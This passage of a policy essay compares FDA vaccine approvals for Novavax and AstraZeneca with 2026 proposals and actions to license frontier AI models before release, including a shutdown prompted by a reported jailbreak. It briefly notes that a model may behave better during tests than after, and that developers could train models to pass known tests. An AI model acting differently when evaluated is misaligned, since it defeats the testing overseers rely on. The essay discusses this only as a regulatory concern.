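The narrower approval had respectable support. In NEJM's *The Pros and Cons of the Latest FDA Actions on COVID Vaccines* (2025), Paul Sax, an infectious disease physician, observed that it brought US policy closer to that of other countries, and that the previous FDA commissioner had also called for new trials. Most of the criticism was about how the officials had reached the decision. In Medical Brief's *FDA global standing at risk with Covid vaccine deviations* (2025), four former officials pointed out that the law requires the FDA to decide on the evidence of effectiveness, not on the health department's "shifting priorities". They added that the FDA normally changes its policy through published guidance that outsiders can comment on.

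Krause's criticism is significant because in 2020, as an FDA official, he had defended making companies wait for two months of safety data. The two positions are consistent because the FDA had announced the two-month rule before any company applied, so manufacturers could plan for it, even if it may have been excessive. In 2025, political appointees asked Novavax for more after it had satisfied the staff whose job was to judge the application. No company can prepare for that, and Krause and Borio warned that it would discourage investment in new medicines well beyond vaccines.

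These two kinds of delay also need different remedies. If a regulator is too cautious, Congress can lower the standard of evidence or set a shorter deadline. Neither change would have helped Novavax in 2025, because it had already met the standard and the deadline had passed. A rule that made it harder for appointees to overrule the reviewers would have helped. But in 2021 Yglesias had wanted roughly the opposite, for the president to push the AstraZeneca vaccine past a slow agency. A president with the power to do that can also appoint people who hold up a vaccine the agency's scientists want to approve.

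### The vaccine in 2026

In July 2025 the FDA gave notice that it would revoke the vaccine's emergency use authorization, which had covered everyone aged 12 and over. After that, healthy people under 65 would be able to get the vaccine only if a doctor prescribed it outside its approved use. According to the FDA memo recommending the revocation, safety concerns were not the reason.

The French company Sanofi now holds the licence. On 27 August 2026 the FDA approved the version for the 2026–27 season, 73 days after Sanofi's request. It is one of four COVID vaccines approved in the United States, according to Reuters' *US FDA approves updated COVID vaccines for 2026-27 season* (2026), and the only one based on protein. Demand for all four is weak. Only 22% of Americans aged 65 and over got a COVID vaccine in the 2025–26 season, down from 29% the year before, according to Colpitts' *2026-2027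 COVID-19 Vaccine Update* (2026).

The FDA has already dropped one of the studies it asked for. In August 2025, it had added a placebo-controlled trial, separate from the efficacy trial agreed in May, to look for lingering spike protein from the vaccine in people aged 50 to 64. A year later, Sanofi asked to be excused from this added trial. The FDA agreed the same day, citing "operational and feasibility challenges" (*Supplement Approval*, 2026), and accepted a nonclinical study and a new analysis of old trial data instead.

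## What the two cases imply for licensing AI models

Academics, company heads and officials have suggested for years that governments should regulate AI the way the FDA regulates medicines. In 2026 the US government came close to doing so, and people began to argue about AI models, as they long had about drugs, over whether a cautious regulator causes more deaths than it prevents.

### What an "FDA for AI" would require

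*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval regulation as a combination of two powers. The regulator requires a company to test its product before release, then uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. Each power strengthens the other. Companies follow the testing rules because they need the regulator's permission, and a company with more products on the way has good reason to keep the regulator's trust.

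Under such a rule, the developer of a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability) might have to test whether the model could help someone break into a bank's computers, submit the results and wait for a decision. Some proposals would require permission before the company trains the model.

The AI Now Institute, a research group, traces the idea of pre-approval for AI back to 2017 and lists many of its backers. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt compared opaque algorithms to complex drugs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. AI Now itself did not endorse the idea. It thought pre-approval would make companies check their systems before the public used them, but could also turn into box-ticking and let the industry capture its regulator.

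### The events of 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected partners. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order that would keep such models from the public until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). In May President Trump also pulled a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security.

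On 2 June Trump signed a milder order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licence. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

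Ten days later the government used a different law. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a new model, to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a few partners. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers describing a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models under export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. It trained a new filter, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

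At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, then waited 12 days for permission to release it broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this as de facto licensing. A White House official denied giving approvals, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. But two leading developers had held back models until the government was satisfied, as they would have to under a licensing system.

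The administration finished its "voluntary framework" in August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The framework reportedly exempts lower-cost open models, whose files anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the big companies have read the rules, but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

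### What opponents take from the FDA's record

The Abundance Institute, a think tank that opposes AI licensing, makes the most use of the FDA's history. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in its newsletter Out of Control, starts with beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA first approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article attributes thousands of deaths a year to beta-blocker delays. It also repeats the argument from blame, and calls the people who died waiting an "invisible graveyard".

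The article mentions the pandemic only in one sentence about COVID tests, which FDA procedures held up in early 2020, and doesn't mention vaccines. Tests are the easier case for critics because a second test can correct a false result, whereas an injection can't be undone. The testing delays are therefore weaker evidence about products that can do serious harm. Using the AstraZeneca and Novavax delays against AI licensing is an inference that the article doesn't make. Some supporters of licensing bring up the COVID vaccines for another purpose. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the government's vaccine programme as an example of officials acting only after a disaster has begun.

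The Abundance Institute also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model lasts. But the drug figure includes all the research and trials, and the FDA reviewed the first COVID vaccines in about three weeks. A more useful comparison is between the time a review would take and the model's lifespan.

| Wait | Days | Share of a 10- to 15-month life |
| --- | --- | --- |
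| GPT-5.6, limited launch to permission | 12 | 3–4% |
| Fable 5, shutdown to return | 19 | 4–6% |
| FDA review of Pfizer's vaccine | 21 | 5–7% |
| Longest access period in the June order | 30 | 7–10% |
| Longest access period in the May draft | 90 | 20–30% |
| FDA review of Novavax's vaccine | 163 | 36–54% |

A one-month review looks tolerable, especially if the company is still running its own tests on the model. A review that took as long as Novavax's would use up a third to a half of the model's useful life.

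Other objections have little to do with the FDA. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that models are information products, more like publications than drugs, and that the United States has long refused to make publishers get permission first, a requirement lawyers call prior restraint. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow it for AI models if Congress passed a law and the procedure had proper safeguards. Castro also expects political interference and points out that foreign developers would continue their work regardless.

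The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks the White House's version may be worse, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds through an established process, while the White House has published no standards and offers no appeal. Political appointees held up Novavax's licence in 2025, which suggests that Cato expects too much of an established process. But Prasad eventually published his reasons for narrowing the approval, so outsiders could dispute them. The letter that shut down Fable 5 gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

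### Mowshowitz's position

Mowshowitz did not side with the opponents of pre-approval for AI models, although his pandemic posts alone might suggest he would. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, published in May 2026, he accepted nearly all of their objections. He agreed that pre-approval would slow the spread of AI's benefits, favour companies with connections and give other countries a reason to avoid American models, and he considered these drawbacks serious.

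He still thought that a well-built system would be good and eventually necessary, "perhaps soon or even now". It would cover only the biggest models from the leading companies, under formal procedures that officials would find hard to abuse. He argued that letting companies release everything unchecked could have worked only if AI had stopped improving, which it hadn't. He conceded that earlier proposals had come too soon and that this one might have too, but wrote that a rule for an exponentially improving technology comes either too early or too late.

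He mainly feared that the government would improvise, deciding case by case. If it was going to review models, he wanted it to work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. CAISI already had agreements with five companies, and he said its tests had not noticeably slowed releases. He would have welcomed the tests even if CAISI had no power to block a model. The Fable 5 shutdown, about five weeks later, was the kind of decision he had warned about.

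His criticism of the FDA is compatible with wanting a regulator for AI, though the post mentions neither the FDA nor vaccines and so doesn't explain how. His clot calculation of March 2021 used the number of reported cases to put a rough upper limit on the harm the AstraZeneca vaccine could do. Nobody can make that calculation for a new frontier model, because there is no count of attacks per million users and the worst outcome might be something that has never happened before.

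An AI regulator could still be subject to the incentives he described in 2021. Officials who expected blame for a cyberattack, but not for delaying a useful model, would be slow too. His narrow scope limits the damage their delays could do.

### Where vaccines and AI models differ

A vaccine's side effects fall on the person who takes it, who also gets much of the benefit. A criminal could use an AI model to attack a hospital, harming patients who never agreed to the risk. A user's willingness to accept risk therefore matters less with AI than with vaccines, and the government has a stronger reason to intervene.

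On the other hand, a company can withdraw some models faster than anyone could withdraw a vaccine. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 for all its customers after one letter. If a model runs on the company's own computers, a regulator could allow its release, monitor it and stop it if necessary, although that wouldn't undo attacks the model had already helped with. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A check before release is therefore most useful for highly capable open models, so the reported exemption makes sense only if the models it covers are much weaker than the leading ones.

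The FDA's method fits AI worst on measurement, which Carpenter and Ezell rank with enforcement as the greatest obstacle. Drug regulators mostly know what to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens from large samples. AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but they tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does afterwards.

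Even extensive testing can miss problems. Anthropic, two governments and several outside groups had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, yet three days after the launch the government had heard of a way around them. The AstraZeneca clots also came to light only after release. Neither discovery was enough by itself to justify a withdrawal. The clots had to be weighed against the risk from COVID, and the jailbreak against what attackers could already do with other models. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If that is right, the shutdown prevented very little, but this is the company's own analysis, and the government has not published one.

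Models also change more often than vaccines. The FDA had to decide whether Novavax's vaccine was still the same product after a move to another factory or an update for a new strain. Developers keep adjusting their models, and customers train them further or connect them to other software. Any of these changes can alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell see no clear point at which a changed model becomes a new one. Fable 5 came back with a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Requiring a new approval for each change like that would discourage companies from fixing faults.

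The harm from waiting depends on what people can use in the meantime. In February 2021, most Americans who wanted a vaccine could not get one. When Fable 5 was shut down, customers still had Anthropic's other models, so the shutdown was more like not having AstraZeneca's vaccine in the summer of 2021, when the country had plenty of others. The loss would be greater for people defending computer systems, who need the strongest model before attackers get something similar.

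I think the most important difference is in what a refusal achieves.

The AstraZeneca doses stored in Baltimore neither helped nor harmed anyone. But a company can keep using a model it hasn't released, and so can any partners that the company or the government chooses. Carpenter and Ezell add that the model might be stolen, whereas few people would want to steal a failed drug. A licence for public release leaves those dangers in place and gives insiders a head start.

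For that reason Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for example before a large training run. The government might be able to detect such runs because they use so much computing power, though training methods that need less of it would make detection harder. The United States could keep the AstraZeneca vaccine off its market, but Americans can download open models from foreign developers, so international agreement matters more for AI than for medicines.

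Carpenter and Ezell would start with lighter rules and learn from them, such as making developers register models and report test results and accidents. They don't conclude that approval of AI models is impossible, and they take no position on how well approval works for drugs. American drug regulation also grew in stages. In 1906 Congress gave the government power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and companies had to prove effectiveness only from 1962. Starting with lighter rules is risky, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, because the first AI disaster might be too severe to recover from. Duties that apply after release are also easy to neglect. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

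### Rules that the vaccine cases support

The best argument for requiring written decisions is that AstraZeneca never applied for US authorization, so there was no refusal that anyone could challenge. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 was similar because the company was responding to a request, not a formal decision. A law could treat any official request to hold back a model as a decision and require the government to publish its reasons, with sensitive details removed. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pair any temporary power to restrict models with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic has also called for a transparent legal process through which the government could block unsafe releases.

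Novavax's 163-day review supports setting a deadline, but the FDA missed its deadline in 2025, so a deadline also needs a remedy for when the regulator misses it. One remedy is to let the company release its model if the regulator doesn't answer in time. That would suit a model the company can later switch off. For an open model, or one that has shown a dangerous ability in testing, it would be safer to let the company ask a court to order a prompt decision. A deadline would not have helped AstraZeneca's vaccine, because the company never applied.

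The late demand for another Novavax trial also supports setting the standard in advance. Anthropic had no public standard to consult on how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. The company and several others are now drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A regulator could start from a scale like this, though it shouldn't let the companies set their own threshold.

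Who applies the standard also matters. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that CAISI run evaluations instead of the intelligence and cyber agencies, whose tests are classified. Some tests probably have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass them. But the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it shut down Fable 5, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or hostility. Published rules and a civilian tester would make it easier to check the motive for such a decision.

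Both vaccines support giving weight to foreign reviews, since European regulators had authorized each of them while Americans were still waiting. The Swiss doubts about AstraZeneca show that good regulators disagree, so a foreign approval should probably shorten a review without replacing it. AI has few approvals to recognize so far. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only when companies agree, as Mowshowitz pointed out. American officials could still accept its results instead of repeating the tests.

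The blood clots linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine are a reason to allow partial approvals, like Britain's decision to steer only younger people away from it. The equivalent for AI is a staged release, in which the people who defend hospitals and banks get a model before the general public. Someone has to choose those early users, and the Center for American Progress imagines a White House abusing that power by secretly giving a new model to one party's national committee before an election and withholding it from the other's. The criteria for choosing early users would therefore need to be as public as the safety standard.
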